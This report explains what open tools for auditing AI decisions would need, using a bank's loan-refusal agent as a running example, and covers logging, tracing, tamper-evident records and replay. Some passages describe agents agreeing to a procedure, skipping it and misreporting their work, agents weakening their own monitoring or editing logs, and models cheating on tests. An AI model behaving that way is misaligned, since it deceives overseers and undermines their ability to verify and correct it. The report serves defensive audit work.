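# Open Infrastructure for Explaining and Auditing AI Systems: What the Tools Would Need to Provide

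## What it means to audit a model's decision, and what tools exist

In an AI audit, someone independent of a system's builders systematically examines whether the system meets a stated standard or claim. The claim might be that a hiring program treats men and women alike, or that a medical model is as accurate as its maker advertises. Auditors' tools include software that tests a model, templates for documenting it, checklists, and databases of past incidents. These tools form an open infrastructure when anyone may use, inspect and build on them, and somebody maintains them for common use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as too new a field to have the kind of established tools and metrics that auditors of company accounts or hospitals can rely on.

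### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan and uploads her payslips and bank statements. The bank gives her application to an AI agent, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that can operate other software. The agent copies her income, debts and length of employment from the documents and sends them to a scoring model, a separate statistical model that uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely she is to repay. Her score is below the bank's threshold. The agent then writes to her that the bank is refusing the loan because her income is too low for her debts.

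She suspects a mistake, which could have happened in many places. The agent may have misread a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. The bank may have switched to a new version of the scoring model that week. The score may be calculated correctly from the figures and still reflect years in which the bank lent little to people from her district. The bank may also have had good reasons to refuse her that differ from those in the letter.

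An auditor who takes up her complaint would want to know which files the agent opened, which figures it sent, and what it received. The auditor would also ask which version of each model was running, what data had shaped it, why these figures led to this score, and why the agent gave the reason it did. The next question is whether the same thing would happen to others. If the agent misreads every fortnightly payslip, the bank has wrongly turned away many more people, and correcting one file won't help them. Nearly all the evidence comes from the bank, which has an interest in how the audit turns out, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust the answers.

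### Records, origins, explanations and audits

As the loan example shows, a company that logs its system's actions may still be unable to explain them, and a system with good documentation may not have passed an audit.

Suppose the bank keeps a complete log, a time-ordered record of events in the running system. The auditor can find the income figure that the agent sent and the score that it got back, but not why that income produced that score. The refusal letter is an explanation, an account of why a system produced an output, addressed to a particular reader. The bank can send such a letter without having logged anything, but then nobody can establish which income figure the agent used, or whether income had much effect on the score. The bank may also have excellent records of provenance, the documented origin and history of a model or dataset. These would show who trained the scoring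 model, on which loans, and when the current version went into service, but they would contain nothing about this applicant's payslips.

An audit does not require logs, training records or explanations. A newspaper might well discover discrimination by sending the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's district and comparing the refusals. Even if the bank has all of these materials in order, it has not been audited until someone independent examines its decisions.

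Verma and colleagues similarly define auditability as the capacity of a system for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. They add that transparency and explainability help, and they include the older notion of "reviewability", which rests on thorough documentation and access to system logs. Reviewability matters for the applicant because paired applications can reveal a pattern across many people but not what the agent did with her own file.

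An audit is also only part of holding someone to account. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a general definition from political theory, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's examples of actions that call for accountability include deciding who gets a loan. An audit supplies the information and perhaps a judgement, but the sanction has to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a regulator, or customers who leave.

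### Who does the auditing

The bank's own staff can audit the agent, as long as they are not on the team that built it. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, calls this a first-party or internal audit, and calls an audit by a contracted vendor "second-party". A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, a university group or a newsroom, belongs to neither the organisation under audit nor its customers.

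Internal auditors have better access to a system than external auditors do. They can read its source code and training data, and can do so before it is deployed. But according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External audits that take place after launch lead to repairs only after some of the harm has spread. External auditors' access also varies widely, from only a system's inputs and outputs to its full internal workings.

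*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) is more critical, warning that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing" and that external auditing, though better, needs credible standards. Those standards were scarce when Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near algorithmic auditing, and concluded that a claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify, whether the auditor was internal or external. A customer who reads on the bank's website that its lending system "has passed an independent audit" learns little without knowing who did the audit, what standard they used, and what they saw.

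### From housing tests to audit tools

Sending out matched applications is much older than AI. To detect housing discrimination, researchers would send a landlord two testers who were alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and record any difference in treatment over many visits. In 2014, as Kun recounts, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed examining algorithms in a similar way. Their designs ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with a system and recording how it behaved. Online platforms were the first targets. Journalists took up the idea too, and in 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

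Outsiders carried out these audits. In 2020 researchers turned to what companies could do themselves. Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a framework for internal audits with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The bank's auditors would first establish what the agent is for and whom it could harm, then map who built which part, gather the documents, run tests, and weigh the results against the bank's stated principles. Each stage has its own documentation requirements, which leave a record for later readers. In the same year Miles Brundage and many co-authors called for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI, meaning records that would let an investigator reconstruct how a system was built and what it did.

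Both proposals assume that someone has the tools. Deb Raji took up that problem in 2022 as a fellow at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, with a project called Open Source Audit Tooling. It started from two questions, what auditors need to succeed and how to give people a reason to build it. The plan was to survey existing tools, look for ways to fill the gaps, and then launch the most promising one. Mozilla chose open source because it believed that open software has historically helped communities agree on shared norms and vocabulary, as well as supplying them with programs.

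### What auditors have and what they lack

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), by Ojewale, Steed, Raji and two colleagues, is the kind of survey that the project had planned. They interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, at 24 organisations that included technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. They also collected tools, beginning in August 2022 with academic audits, press reports and existing lists, and continuing through September 2023 with searches on Google and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The later version of the study, which Kun cites, includes 435 tools, sorted by the stage of an audit at which they are useful.

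| Stage | What the tools are for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms that deserve an audit | AI Incident Database |
| Standards identification and management | Settling the norms to test against, and documenting a system | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Controlled access to a model or its data through shared or operator-run systems | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
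| Data collection | Gathering evidence of a system's behaviour from outside | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, to which users donate data |
| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy or fairness, explaining outputs | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets |
| Advocacy | Organising action in response to the results | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

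Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their search was biased toward North America and Europe, because they found interviewees through their own networks and tools mostly through English-language searches.

The tools are very unevenly spread. Of the 390 tools in the study's preprint, nearly half were for standards and about three in ten were for performance analysis. About a dozen were for transparency infrastructure, and two were for audit communication.

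There are many standards, but many of them are statements of principle from non-profits and government agencies, and few include any code or data. Some interviewees found them too vague to use, and others found them too narrowly focused on fairness. One asked, "What are we auditing for?" An auditor at the bank would have the same difficulty, because a principle that lending must be fair does not specify how large a gap in refusal rates is acceptable.

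Interviewees were unsure that popular performance analysis methods measure what they are supposed to measure, and they wanted methods open to inspection. Yet performance analysis tools were proprietary more often than other tools, and an auditor who uses one of the proprietary tools on a closed model has to trust a second closed system. Fairness metrics and explanation methods are plentiful, but tools often don't check whether a system works at all, which in the example would mean checking whether the agent can read a payslip.

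Poor access to evidence was among the most frequent complaints. Tools that companies host for outsiders to examine their systems are mostly proprietary, and for-profit firms built three quarters of those in the preprint. Tools for collecting data from outside are mostly open source, and more often come from non-profits, academics and government. A company that controls access can raise the price, withhold details such as the model version, or require auditors to disclose in advance what they are looking for. Auditors who collect data themselves depend on scrapers (programs that copy information from web pages), which break constantly. These auditors also risk retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising algorithm with data that users had donated.

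One journalist interviewed wanted an "inspectability API", a standard, compulsory interface that researchers' programs could query to test how a platform treats different profiles in different places. Applied to lending, this would require the bank to accept test applications and let an auditor change one detail at a time. Such access seems more valuable for lending than for social media, because it is far easier to open a false account on a platform than to invent a borrower who passes a bank's identity checks. But the journalist did not trust platforms to provide access honestly, and argued that studying outputs from the outside often reveals more than a guided look inside.

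Few tools support the work that follows the analysis. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports. An auditor who discovered that the bank's agent misreads fortnightly payslips would have had no shared place to record the error, and an auditor of another bank with the same agent would have had to find it independently. Some interviewees never reached the reporting stage because the organisation under audit had blocked publication or narrowed the audit's scope.

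More open code would not fix this by itself. Around three quarters of the tools in the preprint were already free and open source, but practitioners still judged them inadequate and often built their own. Similarly, in an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 62% used existing tools, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Nobody was responsible for maintaining the tools or making them work together. Funders in many fields prefer new projects to maintenance. Interviewees asked for lasting funding, and all of them saw a need for shared infrastructure.

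### Additions since 2023

The study's data end before agents like the bank's came into wide use. Much of what has been added since belongs to the stages that already had the most tools. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) is an openly licensed, machine-readable vocabulary of risks, linked to 18 outside frameworks, with a separate category for agents. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gained a dataset in October 2026 that matches each duty under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. In November it gained a beginner's program that calculates approval rates for each group in a spreadsheet. If the bank provided a spreadsheet of its loan decisions, an auditor could run the program on it in minutes. An earlier entry in the OECD catalogue, the open-source framework GovLLM, uses a panel of small language models to judge every response while a system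 is running.

Some newer work addresses the neglected stages. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a format for reporting an evaluation's methods and context. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026) reports on workshops in which people without AI expertise helped design audit tools, with two health applications as test cases. Language coverage is another gap. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that builds on the tool survey, criticises evaluation tools for working in a single language. It reports that tests in six languages exposed large weaknesses in language models, which could affect an applicant whose payslips are in Portuguese.

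Better standards and better software both have limits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, warns that an audit can comply with a standard without securing accountability. *PASTA* (2026) reviews automated governance tools and finds that those that verify a system's behaviour rely on manual input and fixed rules, and adapt poorly when the source code is closed to outsiders.

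The evidence for agents is weaker. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that publicly available agent code often lacks even minimal conditions for accountability. It relies on 617 findings from a security scanner, 269 of them critical, and reasons that developers who leave basic security holes open are unlikely to have met the more demanding requirements of an audit. That is plausible but indirect, since a program can be insecure and still keep good logs.

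None of these additions gives an outsider a way into a system that its operator wants to keep closed. To answer the applicant's complaint, an open infrastructure would need to support the following:

1. Recording what the system did, from the files the agent opened to the score it received.
2. Making the record tamper-evident, so that an auditor can detect a later change.
3. Tracing the models, the training data and the documents behind the decision to their origins.
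4. Explaining the scoring model's output from the figures that went into it.
5. Explaining the behaviour of the language model, whose stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.
6. Giving outside auditors enough access to test the system for themselves.
7. Verifying claims about a closed model without forcing the bank to disclose it.
8. Reporting the findings in a form that lets other people check them.
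9. Keeping all of this in repair, which takes someone to build it, someone to pay, and a reason for the bank to use it.

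## Recording what the system did

An auditor who opens the refused applicant's file can find only what the bank's software recorded at the time. If a figure is missing, running the agent again may not recover it, because the agent may read the same payslip differently the second time.

### The record of one decision

A useful record includes the time of each step, the exact version of every model used, and the language model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. It also includes the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions to the agent. Changing the settings or the prompt can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. The record should also contain the applicant's inputs and any documents the agent retrieved, such as a page of the bank's lending rules. For each tool call, in which the agent operates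 another program, it should include the parameters sent and the result returned. Finally, it should include the output, any intervention by an employee, and the lending policy in force that day.

Suppose the applicant's employer pays her €1,150 a fortnight, about €2,490 a month, and the agent takes the payslip for a monthly one. The log of her refusal might contain four events:

| Time | Event | Details in the record |
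|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application received | Case number, three uploaded files, versions of the agent and its system prompt |
| 09:14:09 | Documents read | Language model, version and settings; files and lending rules opened; income €1,150 a month, debts €640 a month, 31 months in the job |
| 09:14:15 | Scoring model called | Scoring model version 4.2; sent: income 1,150, debts 640, employment 31; returned: 540 |
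| 09:14:21 | Refusal sent | Full text of the letter; lending policy of 1 September, minimum score 600; no employee reviewed the case |

An auditor with the payslip can locate the mistake at 09:14:09. The scoring model then received the wrong income, so its score of 540 may be correct for the figures it got. Without the two middle entries, the file would hold a low score and a matching letter, and nothing would point to the payslip. The policy matters too, because 540 is a reason to refuse only if the minimum that morning was 600.

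### Joining steps from several programs

The web form, the agent, the language model and the scoring model are separate programs, and some may run at other companies. Their clocks may disagree, and the bank may handle hundreds of applications in the same minute, so timestamps alone won't show which score belongs to which applicant. Engineers solve this by joining the steps into a trace. The program that receives the application creates an identifier for the trace. Each step, called a span, has its own identifier and records those of the trace and of its parent, the step that started it. When the agent calls the scoring model, it sends these identifiers along with the figures, and the scoring service copies them into its own log. Anyone who later collects the logs can group the entries by trace and use the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of steps.

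OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, has extended this method to language models. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the tree for an agent, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top, a `chat` child for each call to the language model and an `execute_tool` child for each tool call. In the loan case, the call to the scoring model would be an `execute_tool` span. The identifiers can also be passed through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

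The project also standardizes field names so that one company's tools can read another's logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the model's settings. It has separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that answered. For example, a program may request `gpt-4` and get an answer from `gpt-4-0613`. An auditor who suspects that a model changed in the week of the refusal needs the dated name.

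With the default settings, however, these traces would not help the applicant much. They leave out prompts, documents, and the parameters and results of tool calls unless the operator chooses to record them. The bank could establish that its agent called a certain model for two seconds and finished normally, but not which income the agent sent. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, Holloran (2026) defends the default on the grounds that prompts contain personal data, can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and would probably have looser access controls there than in a company's own database. These concerns all apply to payslips, but a bank can address them by keeping the contents in a better protected store and putting only a reference to them in the trace.

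Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for an engineer to find out why responses are slow. But an auditor needs the trace of a particular refusal, so a bank that wants to answer complaints has to keep every trace.

Companies already use the conventions, which are still changing. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI, according to the database company Greptime (2026), and version 1.37 renamed the field for a model's provider. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved this part to its own repository. Wang reports that it had made no official release from there by 21 August. Holloran notes that everything there was still labelled "Development" on 4 December, which means that field names can still change. An auditor comparing refusals from different years would have to know which version each log followed.

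The same name can also mean different things in different systems. Holloran gives the example of input tokens, the word fragments a language model reads as its prompt. OpenAI's count includes text the provider cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it, so a program that copies both counts into the same field makes identical prompts look very different in length.

A trace contains only the steps that someone has programmed the software to report, so a missing span may mean that the agent did nothing or that nobody wrote the code to record what it did. Writing that code for each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work under engineers' review. Model providers have also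 begun to supply traces themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic released a public beta of a feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format (Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, 2026).

Inspect, an open-source framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs AI models through evaluations and saves a transcript of each attempt in its own format. According to UK AISI's documentation, its spans likewise carry their own identifier and their parent's, and a ready-made function turns the list of events into a tree. The log files come in two formats, and their layout has changed over time, for instance to avoid storing the same message again at every call to the model. UK AISI therefore advises users to read logs through Inspect's own functions. These return the same structure from either format, so people who use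 them can depend on the logs. But Inspect's format is one institute's format for evaluations, and a bank's live services would not normally write it.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The summary an agent writes at the end of a case may not match what it did, so a bank that relies on it to save effort may have an inaccurate record. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how far such accounts can depart from the agent's actions. Six language models were told to check 50 files by opening each one individually. The software that ran the models logged every tool call, regardless of what the models wrote. With the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions, although the models agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 took a shortcut in all ten of its sessions after agreeing to the procedure each time.

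The zero compliance rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt explicitly told the models not to read in batches, compliance rose to 90% or more for four of the six, while GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 reached 10%. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised the average from zero to about 75%. Shin also tried a single mid-session correction in 30 sessions under the default wording, and it worked in all of them.

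Compliance also varied by task. When required to, models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time but masked personal data before analysing it 4% of the time. A bank's agent might therefore write a fluent justification for every refusal and still have skipped a required check.

Readers couldn't make up for a missing log. Nine people without special training read only the text from 29 pairs of sessions, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Language models judging the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. Scoring from the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate, although it involved an easier choice between two categories. Shin also argues mathematically that no reader, human or machine, can recover from text the parts of an agent's behaviour that the text gives no clue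 to. This is close to true by definition, and it leaves open how much a better reader could learn from the clues the text does contain.

Shin worked alone and used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But the case for logging actions doesn't depend on them, because the software that passes an agent's request to a tool can copy the request without relying on the model. As long as nobody alters the log, the auditor can see that the agent sent the figure €1,150, whatever the agent wrote about it.

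### Why a replay may give a different answer

Even with a full record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the mistake by running the agent again on the same payslip. The provider may have retired the model version, or the bank may have edited the rules that the agent looked up.

A language model's output can also be hard to reproduce because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. At a temperature of zero, it takes the most likely token each time, and some services accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws. But OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

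In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation that remains at zero temperature. They sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

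The cause is how servers do arithmetic. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets zero, because rounding removed the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. In a language model the differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice. An applicant's outcome could therefore depend on how busy the server was. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

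Suppose the agent misreads a fortnightly payslip in eight runs out of 1,000. A single replay would almost certainly show it reading the payslip correctly, and the bank could present that run as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Even 300 replays would have about a 9% chance of missing the error. Repeated runs can estimate how often the error happens to others, but the log is the evidence of what happened to this applicant. The scoring model is easier to check because a conventional statistical model returns the same score for the same figures. An auditor with version 4.2 and the logged inputs can verify the score of 540 exactly.

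### Records from before the decision

The trace of the refusal records version 4.2 of the scoring model, but not who put it into service or which tests it had passed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers a system's whole life, from its training data through adaptation and testing to daily operation. In one of their cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. They argue that in many organisations the evidence would be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and investigators would struggle to piece together a timeline.

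In their design, small pieces of software inside the bank's existing tools report technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change to a prompt. People record their decisions in the same log. A manager might approve a deployment, waive a normal control for a limited time, or formally state that the bank has a licence for the data. Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives the reasons for the decision and any limits on it. All events share a short common format that includes the time, the type of event, the person or program that acted, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and codes that make later changes to the record detectable. A regulated industry can add rules, for example that every deployment needs an earlier approval. If the bank kept such a log, the auditor could filter it for version 4.2 and find out when the bank switched to that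 version, who approved the switch, and whether the tests came before or after.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote an open-source library to demonstrate the design, but the bank case is only a written example. The library's monitor for live services stores fingerprints of each request and response, with at most a short preview. A fingerprint protects the applicant's privacy and lets an auditor confirm that a copy of a request is genuine, but nobody can read the applicant's income from it. The trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If refusals rose on the day of the switch, the auditor would still have to find out whether the new version caused the increase.

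### Duties to record and to keep

A scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log the agent's written reasoning, including rejected plans, although this reasoning may not match what drove its behaviour. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs and use them to raise alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

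The report also recommends that developers let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. That would not necessarily help the applicant, because the agent acts on the bank's behalf, not hers. The principle is advice and does not specify a format.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (here the bank) to monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified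 the result. There is no such list for lending, so Article 12 does not settle whether the bank must log the income figure that its agent sent.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, so companies with different retention periods could each hold part of a trace. If an outside software firm runs the scoring model and the applicant complains after a year, the firm may have lawfully deleted its part while the bank still has the rest.

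### Reading thousands of transcripts

One trace may be enough to settle the applicant's complaint, but finding everyone else whose payslip the agent misread could mean reading thousands of traces. Evaluators of AI models have the same difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation wanted to know whether models had cheated in its tests, but it could not feasibly check every transcript by hand. According to NIST, its parent agency, the centre's staff used Inspect to build a system in which language models review the transcripts.

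Two open tools offer similar help to others. Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary words, then searches the transcripts for it and groups similar results. Transluce's *Inspect* guide describes how to import Inspect's logs directly into Docent. UK AISI worked with the developer Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, which analyses thousands of transcripts in parallel with small programs called scanners. A scanner may look for a fixed pattern, such as the word "fortnightly" on a payslip beside a monthly income in the tool call, or it may ask a language model a question about the transcript. Scout can also read records from several commercial and open-source tracing tools, listed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, so a bank could use it without adopting Inspect.

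A scanner's error rate depends on the question and on the information it receives. Shin's language-model judges had no access to the tool calls, and the best of them was right 60% of the time. An auditor can measure a scanner's error rate by labelling some transcripts by hand and comparing those labels with the scanner's results. Meridian Labs supports this with a list of transcript identifiers and correct answers. A joint paper by the American and British institutes and other evaluators, which NIST summarises, recommends designing and validating a scanner in repeated rounds.

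Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 10,000 refusals rest on a misread payslip, and that a scanner catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the other refusals. It will flag 90 real errors and 495 correct readings, and miss 10 errors. The bank's staff would have 585 files to check by hand instead of 10,000, but an auditor who published the flag count without checking the files would overstate the number of errors almost sixfold.

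## Making the record hard to alter

Suppose that after the applicant complains, someone at the bank notices that the agent mistook her fortnightly pay for her monthly income. An employee with access to the log, which is evidence of the mistake, could change €1,150 to €2,490 in both places it appears. It would then look as if the agent had read the payslip correctly and she had scored 540 on her real income. An auditor could expose the change by rerunning version 4.2 of the scoring model, but only if the bank still has it. An intruder who had interfered with the agent would also have a reason to edit the log, and so might the agent itself. Developers have found AI agents weakening their own monitoring, so the recorder has to run where the agent has no permission to change it.

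Engineers usually respond by making the log tamper-evident, which exposes changes without preventing them. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described such logs in 1999, long before AI agents, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a fast, general-purpose version that runs inside the operating system.

### Chaining the entries

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change in any way. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. It is designed to make finding two inputs with the same hash infeasible.

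In a hash chain, the recorder hashes each event together with the hash of the event before it. Writing H for the hash function, the four events in the applicant's log give:

- h₁ = H(fixed starting value, event 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, event 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, event 3)
- h₄ = H(h₃, event 4)

If an employee changes the income in event 2, the event no longer matches h₂. If the employee also replaces h₂, then h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end. An auditor's program recomputes the chain from the start and looks for the first mismatch. The recorder must put every event into one fixed format before hashing it, because the same data with its fields in a different order would produce a different hash.

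The chain alone offers little protection against tampering by the bank. Someone who can write to the log can change event 2 and recompute every hash after it in well under a second, and the new chain will pass the check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, since the first three events still form a valid chain.

A digital signature is a partial remedy. The recorder signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't sign a rewritten chain. But the bank has its own key, so it can still sign a false log.

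### Proving that one event is in the log

To detect changes made by the bank as well, the latest hash has to be stored where the bank cannot alter it. An auditor can then compare the log with the stored hash. With a simple chain, however, checking event 3 also requires every later entry, and in a busy bank most of those concern other customers.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the events in pairs. For the applicant's log, a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four events:

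```
                root = H(p, q)
               /              \
        p = H(a, b)        q = H(c, d)
         /      \           /      \
        a        b         c        d
     event 1  event 2   event 3  event 4
```

Suppose the bank publishes the root at 09:15, just after sending the refusal. When the auditor later asks for the call to the scoring model, the bank supplies event 3 and two hashes, d and p. The auditor hashes event 3 to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the published root, event 3 was in the log at 09:15 in exactly this form. The auditor does not need to see the other three events.

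If the bank had changed €1,150 to €2,490 in event 3, the auditor would get a different c, and therefore a different q and root. To hide the change, the bank would have to find false values of d or p that produced the published root, which the hash function is designed to make infeasible.

Doubling the number of events adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 events, so a proof for a log of a million events needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

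### Publishing the root

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the audit log stays within the operator's control. The bank could send the root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, would eventually use a service that meets the EU's standard for "qualified" providers. EU law would then presume that the sealed records are intact. The bank could also record the root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules.

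A timestamping service is cheap, but both sides of a dispute have to accept it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that only a public blockchain lets any outsider check the record without such an agreement, which matters most when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and each company blames the other for the result. The paper acknowledges that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A bank with a regulator is close to that case, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

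Publishing the root also exposes a fork, in which the bank keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different auditor. Both versions can be internally valid, but only one matches the published root. But events logged since the last publication remain unprotected, so a bank that publishes once a day has up to a day to rewrite an entry.

### Four designs from 2026

The simplest tool is AuditWeave (Nakrani, 2026), a small Python library built around a hash chain. Each entry also links to the earlier entries it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. Agent Flight Recorder adds Merkle trees over batches of events and publishes each batch's root on a blockchain. Each root incorporates the previous one, so a reviewer can tell if a batch is missing.

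*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which gives the program that requested a decision a signed receipt showing whether the record has been saved to disk. If the bank sent the applicant this receipt when it refused her, she could later challenge the bank to produce the matching record. Beshane rebuilt the system after the software released with an earlier paper failed to reproduce that paper's performance claims.

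*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental protocol that keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction to carry it out, the action and its observed effect. A logged decision to refuse the applicant would therefore not count as evidence that the letter was sent. The protocol also grades each record. The lowest grade requires only that the record is well formed and its hash is correct. The middle grade adds a signature from a known producer, and the highest requires an independent witness to have signed the latest hash in the chain.

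| Design | Cost and speed | Tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | 22 microseconds per event; 1.21 seconds to verify 100,000 events | Detected all 2,000 edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings | An operator who recomputes the whole chain |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 to publish 100,000 events | Detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork | Actions that bypass the recorder |
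| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | 27,193 requests a second, or about 242 if each waits for the disk | Software tests of tampering and crash recovery; reloaded 100,000 records in 0.96 seconds | An operator who forks the log or restores an older copy |
| AIREP (Abak) | Not measured | All 54 commands in the release test succeeded; an outside developer's verifier agreed on 17 of 18 cases | A witness who signs two conflicting versions |

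The speeds come from different computers and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but they show that hashing takes little time. A language model takes seconds to read a payslip, so a few dozen microseconds more per event would make no noticeable difference to the bank.

The perfect detection rates follow from the mathematics, so they are less impressive than they look. Nakrani treats the 2,000 trials as a check that the code works and acknowledges that a recomputed chain would escape detection.

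Bindschaedler and colleagues' results are more informative because they tested each layer separately. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last event. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the last event. Adding Merkle trees made those changes detectable too, but only publication exposed forks. Their $2.30 estimate assumes batches of 100 events, a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and fees projected from a test network. Publishing on Ethereum itself would cost $6,885 under the same assumptions.

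### When an event counts as saved

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a moment before writing them to the disk. If the bank's system sends the refusal letter and then crashes before the data reach the disk, the record is lost. The software can wait for the disk to confirm each record before it acts, but in Beshane's tests this raised the median response time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput by a factor of about 112.

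*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and saves the decision in a hash chain before returning it. If the system can't save a decision, it doesn't return one. Shaw ran it 70 times, 65 of them with a fault such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. A separate program kept its own list of every request and answer and compared it with the chain. None of the 125,112 decisions the system returned was missing from the chain.

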